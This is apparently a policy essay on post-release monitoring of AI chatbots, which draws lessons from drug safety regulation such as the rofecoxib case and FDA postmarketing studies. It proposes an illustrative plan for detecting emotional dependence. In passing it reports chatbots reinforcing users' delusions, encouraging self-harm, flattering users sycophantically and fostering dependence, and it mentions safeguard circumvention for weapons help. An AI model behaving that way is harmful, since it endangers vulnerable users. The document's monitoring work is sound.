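Newer studies have looked for harm in several ways, each with the limits one would expect from its method. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports on a review of health records at a large American medical centre. Chatbot use was associated with worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of patients, and 61% of those cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Unlike chat logs, health records can confirm illness. But they usually mention a chatbot only if the patient brought it up or a doctor thought to ask, so a review of them has some of the weaknesses of spontaneous reports. The 61% figure also does not by itself show that first-episode patients are at higher risk, because they may be younger and use chatbots more.

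Chat logs, by contrast, can show in detail how a conversation goes wrong. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of conversations with delusional users, in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Because the researchers studied people who already had delusions, the analysis cannot show how often this happens among users in general.

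Counts of incidents are even harder to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring (2026)* used a language model to search an OECD database for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found eight clear matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Incident counts like these also reflect press coverage and growth in chatbot use. The rofecoxib reports rose most steeply after people had stopped taking the drug, so a sharp rise in reports is poor evidence that harm has increased.

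Companies can avoid this problem by sampling conversations at random. *Who's in Charge? (2026)* did this with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and looked for signs that conversations could weaken people's control over their own beliefs and decisions. It also looked for conditions that might make this more likely, such as treating the AI as an authority or being unable to manage daily life without it. The screening software kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem of these kinds. A company could use random samples to estimate how often such problems occur and compare the rate from one model to the next.

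The researchers chose four of these conditions partly because they could identify them from a single conversation. That is a sensible way to begin, but dependence is a pattern that lasts for months. Someone may mention it in one conversation, though many dependent people never will.

### What logs can and cannot show

Monitoring is most likely to catch a harm early if the harm is frequent, appears in the conversation itself and starts soon after a change to the product. Sycophancy was like this, as are insults, wrong answers to common medical questions and a sudden drop in how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A developer can count these every day and compare each new version with the last. A rare harm may still be detectable if the product has enough users, the software that searches for the harm makes few mistakes, and someone decided in advance to look for it.

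Finding a pattern is also easier than helping the person affected. The Pulitzer Center's account of OpenAI's overstretched review team suggests that a company may have evidence of an emergency in its records but read it too late.

Harms that happen outside the product are much harder to find. If a chatbot gives someone bad advice about a medicine and they end up in hospital, the log may show only the advice. If a user dies, the company sees only that they stopped using their account, which also happens when people lose interest. A job applicant rejected by hiring software never used the software themselves. The company could learn about these outcomes only from a hospital, an employer or a later survey of users.

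The same difficulty affects simpler medical AI. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes formal tests for software that predicts or diagnoses illness. A hospital would first test whether its patients or their data had changed, and then whether the software's accuracy had fallen by more than an agreed amount. The method is sound, but the second test requires the correct diagnoses, which are often late, expensive or never obtained. If software warns of a dangerous infection, doctors give antibiotics and the patient stays well, nobody may ever learn whether the warning was right. Dolin and colleagues leave language models out of their proposal because monitoring is still unsolved even for these more predictable systems.

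Delayed harms are a problem even when the outcome is easy to measure. Suppose that relying on a chatbot for schoolwork weakens students' writing after two years. A company with 100 million student users still has to wait two years, and by then the students will have used many versions of the model. Early signs, such as students asking for whole essays instead of comments on drafts, could help. But someone has to run at least one long study to show that those signs predict worse writing.

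Some harms come from many AI systems at once. A student may use one company's chatbot at school, another's at home and a third built into a word processor. Each company sees only part of this use and can't tell whether its own product contributed to a harm. There may also be no good comparison group, since students who never use AI are becoming rare and are probably unusual in other ways. A single developer's monitoring plan is therefore unsuited to finding these harms. They call for a system closer to Sentinel, with a public body that combines data from several companies with school or health records and starts collecting them before nearly everyone has used AI.

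## Are monitoring plans carried out, and do they change decisions?

Detecting a harm early helps only if someone acts on it. Within a year of rofecoxib's withdrawal, specialists were arguing about whether the evidence had come too late or the people in charge had failed to use it.

Ralph Edwards directed the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which manages the World Health Organization's collection of spontaneous reports. In *Better decisions and communication needed rather than regulation* (2005), he blamed the people in charge, arguing that rofecoxib had exposed problems with decisions and communication, "not scientific ones". He feared that "hysteria" over the drug would push regulators into new detection methods without anyone properly checking that they were better.

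This was too generous to the existing methods. In the collection of reports that Edwards's own centre managed, the link between rofecoxib and heart attacks crossed the usual threshold only after the withdrawal. But regulators had reason to worry without those reports, because the FDA had held the VIGOR results since June 2000. Prescrire also blamed decisions, heading part of its account "Abundant evidence, feeble decisions". French health insurance paid about €116 million for rofecoxib in 2002 and €125 million in 2003.

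Other critics stressed that nobody had ordered the decisive study. Langton and colleagues wanted regulators to have consistent procedures for investigating a suspected harm, particularly when a drug for a non-fatal illness might cause deaths. Jüni and colleagues called on Merck and the FDA to explain why they had not kept summarising the evidence as it accumulated, according to KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn*. Researchers in France did start a study, Cadeus, in September 2003, but it was designed to describe the people who took NSAIDs, and its results were not due until March 2005, about six months after rofecoxib left the market.

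If Edwards was right, a duty to monitor could produce a lot of paperwork without improving bad decisions, so a plan should mainly specify who must act and on what evidence. A plan should mainly state the question and set a deadline for answering it if the other critics were right. The two views are closer than they seem, because the decision not to pool Merck's placebo-controlled trials in 2001 left everyone without the evidence they needed for the next decision.

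### Most uncertainties stay open

In *Risk management plans as a tool for proactive pharmacovigilance* (2014), Niels Vermeer of Utrecht University and colleagues followed the European plans for 48 new drugs. These were either biological drugs, made from living sources, or conventional drugs for long-term use. The first plans listed more than 600 safety concerns, with a median of 13 per drug, according to an interview with Vermeer in World Pharmaceuticals. About 74% of these concerns were uncertainties, meaning potential risks or missing information.

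Five years after approval, companies and regulators had resolved 20.7% of the original uncertainties, or roughly 90 out of 450. New uncertainties entered the plans at about the same rate, so the total barely changed. Rofecoxib was on sale for slightly longer than five years. If its heart risk had been a typical entry in one of these plans, companies and regulators would have had about a one in five chance of resolving the uncertainty in that time.

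The study did not measure how many promised studies companies carried out. A company could complete all of them and still have an open question. Vermeer pointed out that five years may be too short to study a harm such as cancer. Sometimes researchers may have learned something useful and added it to the product information, even though the concern stayed on the list. Nobody can say whether plans improved on earlier practice, because regulators did not systematically record what they were unsure about before 2005. Vermeer had still expected a higher figure.

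Japanese plans changed even more slowly. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* followed them for eight years after approval. Of 119 potential risks at the start, 105 were still classified that way at the end. The other 14 had become identified risks, so companies had not dropped any as unfounded. They removed only 7 of 59 items of missing information.

Those suspicions were probably not all correct. The more likely explanation is that clearing a product takes stronger evidence than incriminating it, and nobody is in a hurry to do it. A large trial can clear a product, as the FDA-required trial of varenicline did. Without such a trial, a list of concerns tends to grow, and a long list of permanent concerns doesn't help doctors much.

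European regulators later shortened the lists of safety concerns by narrowing what belongs on them. Under revised guidance described in *Risk Management Plans*, a plan should include an important risk only if it needs further study or special precautions. Missing information now counts only if it concerns an approved use of the drug and there is a scientific reason to expect different safety. This probably helps companies concentrate on serious questions. It also means that a concern can disappear from a plan without anyone resolving it, so later counts of resolved concerns would be hard to compare with Vermeer's.

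### Required studies often run late

The US FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counted 1,636 postmarketing requirements open on 30 September 2024. These are studies that companies must carry out after a drug is approved. Of these, 30% were off schedule, nearly always because they were late. The off-schedule share varied with the legal reason for requiring the study.

| Reason for the requirement | Open studies | Off schedule |
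|---|---|---|
| Confirm a benefit after accelerated approval | 113 | 19 (17%) |
| Investigate a serious safety risk | 885 | 218 (25%) |
| Study the drug in children | 620 | 252 (41%) |
| Confirm a benefit first shown only in animals | 18 | 0 |

The 25% figure for safety studies understates delays, because 334 of the 885 studies were not yet due to start. About 40% of the other 551 were off schedule. But both percentages cover only open studies, so they exclude those that companies finished promptly, and the FDA generally measures delay against the original timetable even when it has agreed to an extension.

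Tracking the requirements from a single year avoids some of these problems. The FDA set 316 in the 2018 fiscal year. At least six years later, companies had fulfilled 35% of them and were late on 24%. The FDA had released companies from another 20%, which it does when a study is no longer feasible or useful, or when the company has withdrawn the drug's application. A release can be sensible, but it means the company no longer has to answer the question. The remaining 65 requirements were on schedule. Companies had sent the FDA a final report for 19 of these and had not finished the other 46.

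Studies in children show how much the official figures can understate delay. When the FDA extends the deadline for one of these studies, the new date replaces the original in its count. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* used the original dates and found that companies had completed 24.3% of 222 studies on time. More than half had received extensions, averaging 2.9 years. Ten years after approval, companies had completed 59.5% of the studies, although 92% were due by then.

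The FDA's figures do not show that companies finish studies sooner when the law requires them. Alongside its requirements, the agency tracks commitments, which are studies that a company agrees in writing to carry out but is not legally required to do. Companies had fulfilled 69 of the 100 commitments made in the 2018 fiscal year, about twice the rate for requirements. The most likely explanation is that companies agree to easier studies and the FDA saves its orders for harder ones, but the figures cannot confirm this.

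### What regulators do with the answers

When companies do finish the required studies, the results often matter. In 2016, *FDA is Issuing More Postmarketing Requirements, but Challenges with Oversight Persist*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that about half of the requirements fulfilled in the 2014 fiscal year led the FDA to order label changes or other safety measures. The other half may also have had value, since a reassuring result is useful too. Nobody knows how many of the changes the FDA would have made anyway, but this is the best evidence that planned studies change decisions.

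The regulator can be as late as the companies. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, examined about 1,400 studies that the FDA requested or required between March 2008 and September 2013. According to RAPS, an association for drug and device regulation professionals, more than half of the FDA's reviews of company submissions were delayed or overdue. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services also criticised the FDA's tracking system, and by March 2024 the FDA had introduced a standard form for progress reports and improved its database. In the 2024 fiscal year, the FDA still did not receive 13% of the progress reports due.

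REMS, the safety programmes the FDA can impose on particular drugs, have a weaker record. In 2013 HHS OIG's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data* reviewed 49 of them, and the FDA judged that only 7 had met all their goals. Another 21 had not, and the remaining 21 had uncertain results or had not been evaluated, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *The agency is not receiving timely reports from industry sponsors*. Nearly half of the companies' assessments left out information the FDA had requested, and the FDA had no power to insist on it. The FDA also had no reliable way to measure whether a programme worked, so the low success rate partly reflects bad measurement.

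The FDA received poor data year after year from two programmes for opioid painkillers, one for fast-acting fentanyl products and one for long-acting opioids. In a later review, HHS OIG examined their records from 2011 to 2017. The long-acting programme was supposed to reduce overdoses and other serious harm, but the data were too poor for the FDA to tell whether it did. The agency asked for better data, but it often sent its comments so late that companies had no time to respond before their next assessment was due. The companies also repeatedly missed their targets for training doctors.

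In 2018 the FDA changed the programme's goals and began to measure voluntary training for doctors instead of harm to patients. Training is much easier to count, but a doctor can complete a course and prescribe as before, especially when deceptive marketing undermines the course's message, as HHS OIG found some manufacturers' marketing did. HHS OIG also thought the FDA's insistence on sound data had kept it focused on data quality for years while the crisis grew. Regulators had made a similar mistake with rofecoxib when they treated the lack of a clear answer as a reason to wait.

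These reviews are old, and the FDA has changed some of its practices since. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* reports that 63 drugs or groups of drugs had a REMS in May 2023, and that the evidence on whether the programmes worked was still mixed. The FDA sometimes ends a REMS. In June 2025 it lifted the requirements for a group of cancer treatments made from patients' own immune cells because it had decided that labels and existing safety information were enough, according to *Gastrointestinal toxicity of targeted cancer therapies in the United States*.

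### Medical AI is mostly monitored by complaint

There is no comparable record for AI, because few developers have had to file plans. The 9% figure for AI health tools with a surveillance plan, which Dolin and colleagues also cite, comes from a 2024 review by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues of 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Because the review was about gaps in reporting, the 9% is best read as the share of devices with surveillance on record. The share whose makers monitor them may be higher.

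The gap between the two could be large, because records on these devices leave out a lot. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 6.1% of devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported safety risks, and at least some of the others surely had risks that went unreported. Still, a hospital choosing between two products cannot rely on a monitoring plan it has no way to see.

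In practice, the FDA depends heavily on reports of individual failures. Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026) that even a perfect version of this system would miss most of what matters. Price points out that software may work worse for one group of patients, or fit badly into a hospital's routine, without causing an injury that anyone connects with it. Performance also changes when the patient population changes. Software for predicting sepsis became much less accurate when the coronavirus pandemic began in 2020, because hospital patients were suddenly very different.

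In practice, the FDA gets almost 97% of its device reports from manufacturers, and neither doctors nor patients have to report anything. For AI devices, 98% of the reports from 2010 to 2023 concerned five products, and most described the problem only as a "malfunction". Problems with other products probably rarely reached the FDA, though the five may have been unusually faulty or popular. Boris Babic and colleagues, who did this analysis in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, add that the reports don't cover some of the most significant risks, such as unrepresentative training data.

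Late reports are a particular problem for software. Nearly a third of manufacturers' reports on medical devices of all kinds arrive late, and most of those are more than six months late. About 43% of recalls of AI devices happen within a year of clearance, so a report that is six months late may arrive after much of the period when it would have been most useful.

Price blames incentives for much of this. Insurers rarely pay hospitals to monitor software continuously, and a hospital gains little by sharing what it finds. Poorer hospitals often cannot afford monitoring, while richer ones may see no reason to monitor. A duty on developers alone would not solve this problem, because the evidence of harm is usually in the hospital.

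### Frontier developers' own promises

California has required large frontier developers to follow their own published frameworks since January 2026, but it is not yet clear whether they do. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on the law, Scott Singer and colleagues were still advising California on basic choices, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also wrote that the state needed more capacity for evaluation.

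Whether anyone can measure compliance will depend largely on how detailed the monitoring plans are. The FDA can report that 30% of required studies are off schedule only because each study has a timetable. If a developer's framework promises to "monitor emerging risks" but gives no dates, no one can tell whether the developer is behind schedule. A developer could also follow its framework fully and never examine whether its chatbot makes teenagers dependent on it, because the frameworks cover catastrophic risks.

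California will need expert checkers who are independent of the companies, but few seem to be available. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

### What makes a plan effective

The case for naming the question in advance is fairly strong. Cadeus could not have resolved the dispute over rofecoxib even if its researchers had finished on time, because they were studying who took the drugs. Platt's work on insurance claims found a signal for heart attacks partly because the researchers had already chosen that outcome. Nobody has compared plans with precise questions to plans with vague ones, but it is hard to see how a vague plan could do better.

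Setting a deadline does not ensure that results appear on time. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* looked at 22 new trials with scheduled dates and available results. In 18 of them, the results became public after the company's deadline for reporting to the FDA, typically 13 months after. A deadline at least lets outsiders see the delay and ask about it. It could plausibly also make a company work faster, but these figures do not show whether it does.

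In the same research, 22 of the 23 new trials that a public registry listed as completed or terminated had reported results there, but academic journals had published only 14 of the 29 studies that should have appeared in them. A law on AI monitoring should therefore require companies to post results in a public register instead of relying on journal articles. Merck's unpublished rofecoxib trials show why this is worth doing. It is less certain whether publication also makes regulators act sooner. According to Citeline's *Drug Safety*, the FDA has proposed releasing summaries of REMS assessments, which might eventually provide some evidence.

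Thresholds for action have the least evidence behind them, mainly because drug plans seldom include binding ones. They might have helped in the opioid programmes. If the original plan had required tighter prescribing limits after any two inconclusive assessments in a row, the FDA would have had to act or explain publicly why it would not. But a badly chosen threshold could take away a useful product because of a false alarm, and a company might design its study so that the results fall just below the threshold.

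The best evidence on enforcement comes from cancer drugs. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compared studies that companies owed after approval in Europe and the United States. A company can lose a conditional European authorisation if it does not supply the missing evidence. The median delay was six months for drugs with this type of authorisation and 29 months for drugs with ordinary approval. In the United States, the median delay was zero for accelerated approval and 17.5 months for regular approval. In the FDA's own table, studies that follow accelerated approval also have the lowest rate of delay among the three large groups.

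We would expect this if companies work faster when their permission to sell is at stake, but there are other explanations. The numbers were small, with only 17 approved uses in the American data. Some companies in the United States also counted as on time because the FDA had released them from the study. And a trial that confirms a cancer drug's benefit can increase its sales, whereas a safety study mostly brings bad news or no news. A company might therefore hurry the cancer trial and neglect the safety study even if the penalties were identical.

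Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, is a rare case in which sales depended on a safety question. Its makers withdrew it in 2005 after three patients developed an often fatal brain infection. Researchers then examined the roughly 3,000 people who had taken it and put the risk at about 1 in 1,000. By 2006 the drug was back on sale in the United States, under a programme that enrolled, counselled and followed every patient. The case, which World Pharmaceuticals describes, shows that regulators and companies can get an answer quickly when sales have stopped. The problem was also easier than rofecoxib's, because doctors who see a very rare brain infection have good reason to suspect an unusual cause.

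Releasing AI models conditionally would put similar pressure on developers, but only if the regulator has enough staff to read the results. If a developer releases a new model every few months and the regulator takes half a year to review each report, its comments will usually be about a model few people still use.

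## Is an AI model enough like a drug for such a plan to work?

Rofecoxib was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so a study that took five years still described the drug on sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) treats this kind of stability as one of several conditions that drug regulation depends on, and asks whether AI meets them.

Drug regulators can identify the product and the company responsible for it. They mostly know which harms to look for and how to measure them. They can tell whether a company has carried out a required test, and a company would struggle to develop and sell a new drug in secret. The number of drug companies is manageable, and doctors and insurers also control which drugs people get.

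Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet, though they think it could later. However, they were writing about approval before release, and monitoring does not require all of the same conditions.

Secret development would undermine an approval system, but it matters much less for monitoring, which starts when people use the product. A chatbot with millions of users is hard to hide. The companies that train frontier models are also few and well known, at least for now. Cheaper training methods could bring in many small developers, which would be harder for a regulator to supervise under either system.

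Carpenter and Ezell think poorly defined risks may be the most important obstacle to AI approval. Testers tend to check for dangers they have already imagined. Financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, for instance, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

This obstacle is smaller for monitoring than for approval, because a monitoring plan is meant to find out how common a harm is. Someone only has to name the harm and find a way to count it. A monitoring plan will still miss a harm that nobody has imagined, as an approval review would.

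For monitoring, it matters at least as much that outsiders can see whether a company has done its tests. Many people outside a drug company know about a clinical trial, including the hospitals and scientists who take part. An AI company can study its users on its own computers and abandon the study without anyone else noticing. Drug companies often finish required studies late even though outsiders know about them, but a public register of planned AI studies would at least let outsiders see which were missing.

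A 1906 law let the US government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them from the market, but the government did not begin reviewing drugs before sale until the 1930s. So a government can usefully regulate a product before it can run an approval system.

### A product that keeps changing

Researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because the patients all took the same drug. But an AI developer can change a model's behaviour by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to new tools. OpenAI deployed four models in its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026.

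Developers can still track one behaviour from model to model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take real conversations with the current model and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They choose a method for counting each kind of misbehaviour, use it to predict how common that misbehaviour will be, and apply the same method to real conversations after release.

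The predictions were useful but uneven. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its predicted rates were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. In the worst case, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2. They also found that rates often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because other parts of the product changed.

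A plan can therefore still work despite frequent updates, but it should track a suspected harm across versions, with quick checks on every new model and longer studies of features that persist.

### One model, many products

A drug usually has a few approved uses, while a single language model may run in thousands of products. Writing a separate plan for each product would be expensive and could hide a fault that the products share.

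*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes capability-based monitoring for hospitals. Older medical AI usually did one job, which hospitals could check on its own, but a language model uses the same few abilities for many jobs. Under the proposal, hospitals would group jobs by the ability they rely on, such as summarising, translating or answering questions, and monitor each group together.

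Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. In each task, the model occasionally leaves out important information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital examines the errors from all three tasks together, it finds that they happen when the model receives too much text at once, and that shortening the input fixes the problem in all three.

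An example with invented numbers shows why combining counts from different tasks helps. Suppose each of three tasks at a hospital normally produces 10 omissions a month and now produces 15. Chance alone would produce 15 or more in about one month in 12, so the staff responsible for one task might reasonably ignore the increase. Together, the three tasks would produce 45 omissions instead of the expected 30, and chance alone would produce 45 or more in less than 1% of months.

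This solves much of the problem that one model serves many products, at least for faults that appear in the model's answers. But combined figures can hide a serious problem in one task if performance on the others improves. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. They also say that nobody has finished listing the relevant capabilities or setting error thresholds, and that hospitals may not know when a supplier has changed its model. Their proposal is a framework with a hypothetical example, so we don't yet know how much earlier it would catch real faults.

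### Deployers, users and missing records

A drug can do harm because a doctor prescribes it badly or someone misuses it, and risk management plans for drugs already cover both. Companies that deploy an AI model can change the product more than doctors or patients can change a drug. One company might use a model to check invoices, while another instructs it to act as a devoted romantic partner. The developer did not design the romantic partner, but the company that did may lack the money, expertise and access to test the underlying model.

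Developers' own research can miss products that other companies build on their models. Williams and colleagues excluded such products built on OpenAI's models, as well as business accounts. A written plan therefore has to state who does which part of the monitoring. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* suggests that developers track changes in the system's performance, while the organisations that adopt it monitor its use and users' safety. This division is sensible for a hospital, but a small app company would need the developer to supply the questionnaires and do the analysis.

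A harder problem is that no medical record connects a person's chatbot use with later depression. Researchers could study rofecoxib in British records because doctors had entered both the prescription and the heart attack. For harms outside the conversation, a plan therefore needs volunteers who agree to answer questions over time, or users' permission to link their chatbot use to their health records. There is also no prescriber to receive a warning and choose something else for the patient, so when a study finds a problem, the developer should change the product instead of relying on users to read a warning.

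### What AI developers can do more easily

AI developers also have some large advantages over drug companies. They can see from chatbot logs when people used the product, for how long and what they discussed, whereas a prescription record doesn't show whether the patient took the drug. Developers can also withdraw a hosted model quickly, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Quick withdrawal can hurt people who have become attached to the product. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when an AI companion's personality changes. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who became distressed because they felt their AI companion gave them too little attention or care. A sudden change to a cooler personality could have the same effect. The developer should still act at once on a dangerous fault, but it can give users notice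 and make the change gradually when the harm is slower.

The greatest advantage is that a staged release can also serve as an experiment. Developers often give a new version to a small share of users first. If they choose those users at random and compare them with everyone else, they can be fairly confident that any large difference comes from the new version. They lose that confidence if they let enthusiasts sign up for early access, because enthusiasts may have differed from other users from the start.

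Software companies already run randomized experiments. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how the team behind a coding assistant randomly assigned users to different models and chose its main measures before each test. The paper also warns that failing to find a significant difference does not prove that two models are equivalent. A small safety study that finds no significant difference therefore does not show that a model is safe.

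Some companies hope to save time by testing on simulated users. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) conclude in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* that, unlike randomised tests on people, which are valid by design, tests on simulated people are valid only if certain assumptions hold. Those assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful. A simulated user cannot become lonely, so a study of emotional harm needs real people.

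### A plan for emotional dependence

Suppose a developer wants to give its general-purpose chat assistant, which has 10 million adult users, a warmer personality. The developer suspects the change could make some users emotionally dependent, meaning they feel they need the assistant and are distressed without it. The assistant and the plan below are invented, but the evidence available at release is real.

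The strongest evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of an AI model that were more or less eager to form a relationship, and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. People with the eager versions were about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. For every 23 people who used an eager version instead of a reserved one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers treat this pattern as a sign of dependence, but it is not a medical diagnosis. They found that the eager versions did not benefit users' emotional or social health.

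Other evidence is less conclusive. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found more dependence among those who used ChatGPT longest each day, but people who are already dependent may use it more. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports that a review of 12 studies did not find enough evidence to call people's bonds with AI true attachment or addiction.

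The effect may also take longer than a month to appear. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up with 114 people from a five-week experiment that had found no measurable rise in dependence. A year later, problematic use was more closely linked to using AI for emotional purposes than to using it often (*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*). The follow-up survey measured purpose and problematic use at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. This finding is still a good reason to run the study for a year and record why people use the assistant.

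A plan modeled on those for drugs would list emotional dependence on an AI assistant as a potential risk and the effects of long-term use as missing information. It should include people who use the assistant mainly for work. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support often grows out of ordinary tasks, and cites reports that such support accounts for about 3% of interactions on general-purpose assistants.

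The developer's main measure could be the 1-to-5 dependence scale in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). After a week of use, participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 1.45, with a standard deviation of 0.73. However, a serious problem might barely change the average, because emotional use is concentrated in a small group, according to MIT Media Lab's *Affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. If 2% of users rose by two points, the average would rise by only 0.04, and detecting that would take about 5,200 people in each group.

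Counting the people with high scores is more efficient. If 5% of users normally score 3 or more, detecting a rise to 7% requires about 2,200 people in each group. The plan below recruits 4,500 per group, on the assumption that half will drop out within a year. All the plan's numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Commitment before release |
|---|---|
| Safety concern | Emotional dependence in adults. Missing information: use for more than a few months, and effects on under-18s. |
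| Check before release | The warmer version does no worse than the current one on tests of how it answers emotionally reliant users. |
| Staged release | A random 10% of adult accounts get the warmer version. Under-18s keep the current one until a separate study reports. |
| Main study | 9,000 adult volunteers, whom the developer assigns at random to the two versions. Both groups get all other updates. |
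| Main measure | Share scoring 3 or more on the dependence scale after 12 months. |
| Early warning | Share of users whose conversations show signs of strong attachment, among 110,000 people per version, after one month. |
| Review dates | Months 1, 3, 6 and 12, by analysts whom the developer does not control. They can stop the study early under a strict limit fixed in advance. |
| Action on the early warning | If signs of attachment are significantly more common with the warmer version, no new accounts get it before the month 3 review. |
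| Action on the final result | If the 95% interval for the difference lies wholly above zero, the old personality returns within 60 days, with notice to users. If the interval rules out a rise of two percentage points, the release can expand. Otherwise it stays at 10% and the study continues. |
| Late result | After 30 days' delay, the old personality returns. |
| Developer's duties | Run and pay for the study, keep the necessary records with consent, and give deployers the questionnaire and analysis. |
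| Deployers' duties | Report how many people use the warmer version and for what. Companion apps survey a random sample of users every six months. Deployers that refuse lose access to the warmer version. |
| Publication | The full plan before release; recruitment and dropout figures at each review; all results within 60 days. No conversations. |

With about 2,250 people left in each group, the study could end in three ways. If 7% had high scores on the warmer version and 5% on the current one, the interval for the difference would run from about 0.6 to 3.4 points, and the developer would restore the old personality. If both groups were at 5%, the interval would extend about 1.3 points either side of zero, and the developer could expand the release. If the warmer group were at 6% and the other at 5%, the interval would include both zero and a two-point rise, so the developer would have to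 keep studying.

Choosing two percentage points means judging how much harm is acceptable. Among 10 million users, a rise of that size would mean 200,000 more people with high dependence scores. A careful regulator might want to detect a rise of half a point, but that would require about 31,000 people in each group to still be answering questions at the end. A study that size might be possible for a large developer but not for a small one.

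The early warning is cheaper because it needs no volunteers. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment, and 110,000 people per group would be enough to detect a rise to 0.2%. But a warmer assistant might lead people to talk more affectionately without making them dependent, so a rise should only pause the release.

Volunteers must be free to leave or switch versions. The analysts should still count anyone who switches as part of their original group, because otherwise the warmer version could look safer just because the people it upset had left it. They should also check whether dropouts differ between the groups. Williams and Scurrell want evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they assess, so the developer could pay into a common fund that a regulator uses to hire the analysts.

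Like any comparison of two versions, this study would not measure the effect of the assistant as a whole. To measure that, the developer could add an experiment like the one in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, but the researchers found no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing. The participants knew how long they had to stop, which may have affected their answers.

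Fang and colleagues had also seen loneliness fall slightly, but among people using a chatbot. Because everyone in their trial used one, they could not rule out causes such as holidays or the time of year. A company could easily present such a result as evidence that its product reduces loneliness, so a plan should name the comparison group before anyone sees the data.

### If the model is open-weight

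Once people can download the model, the parts of the plan that rely on logs, staged access and withdrawal no longer work, so the developer would have to do the main study before publishing the weights. A study of emotional dependence would delay the release by a year or more, so a regulator might accept a shorter trial for a less worrying change.

Open weights also make independent research easier. Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, because their method required adjusting the model's internal workings. Outside researchers can also keep studying the same version for years, even if the developer loses interest.

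After a developer releases a model's weights, the duty to monitor would have to shift towards companies that run the model for large numbers of people. They can survey users and switch versions much as the developer could. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes ways to embed identifiable patterns in a model's output, which could help investigators trace a harmful message to a particular model. If a study found harm, the developer could withhold the weights of its next model.

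### If the harm is rare and catastrophic

A randomised comparison is useless for a risk such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, because it would be unethical to wait to see which group of users caused more deaths. The plan would have to measure earlier steps, such as whether testers can get around the model's safeguards and whether users are trying to do so.

Samples of ordinary conversations are also too small to reliably detect very rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues designed their check to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. A behaviour just below that rate could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion responses. The developer would therefore need software that searches all the traffic the developer can see for specific warning signs, even though this intrudes more on privacy than sampling does. People planning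 an attack would also try to disguise their requests.

The threshold would be one confirmed way around the safeguards, and the developer would then suspend the affected capability within hours, without waiting for a scheduled review. The developer would have to gather most of the evidence before release. It should publish its tests, deadlines and promised responses, as it would for emotional dependence, but send the details of any unfixed weakness only to the regulator, because publishing them could help someone exploit it.
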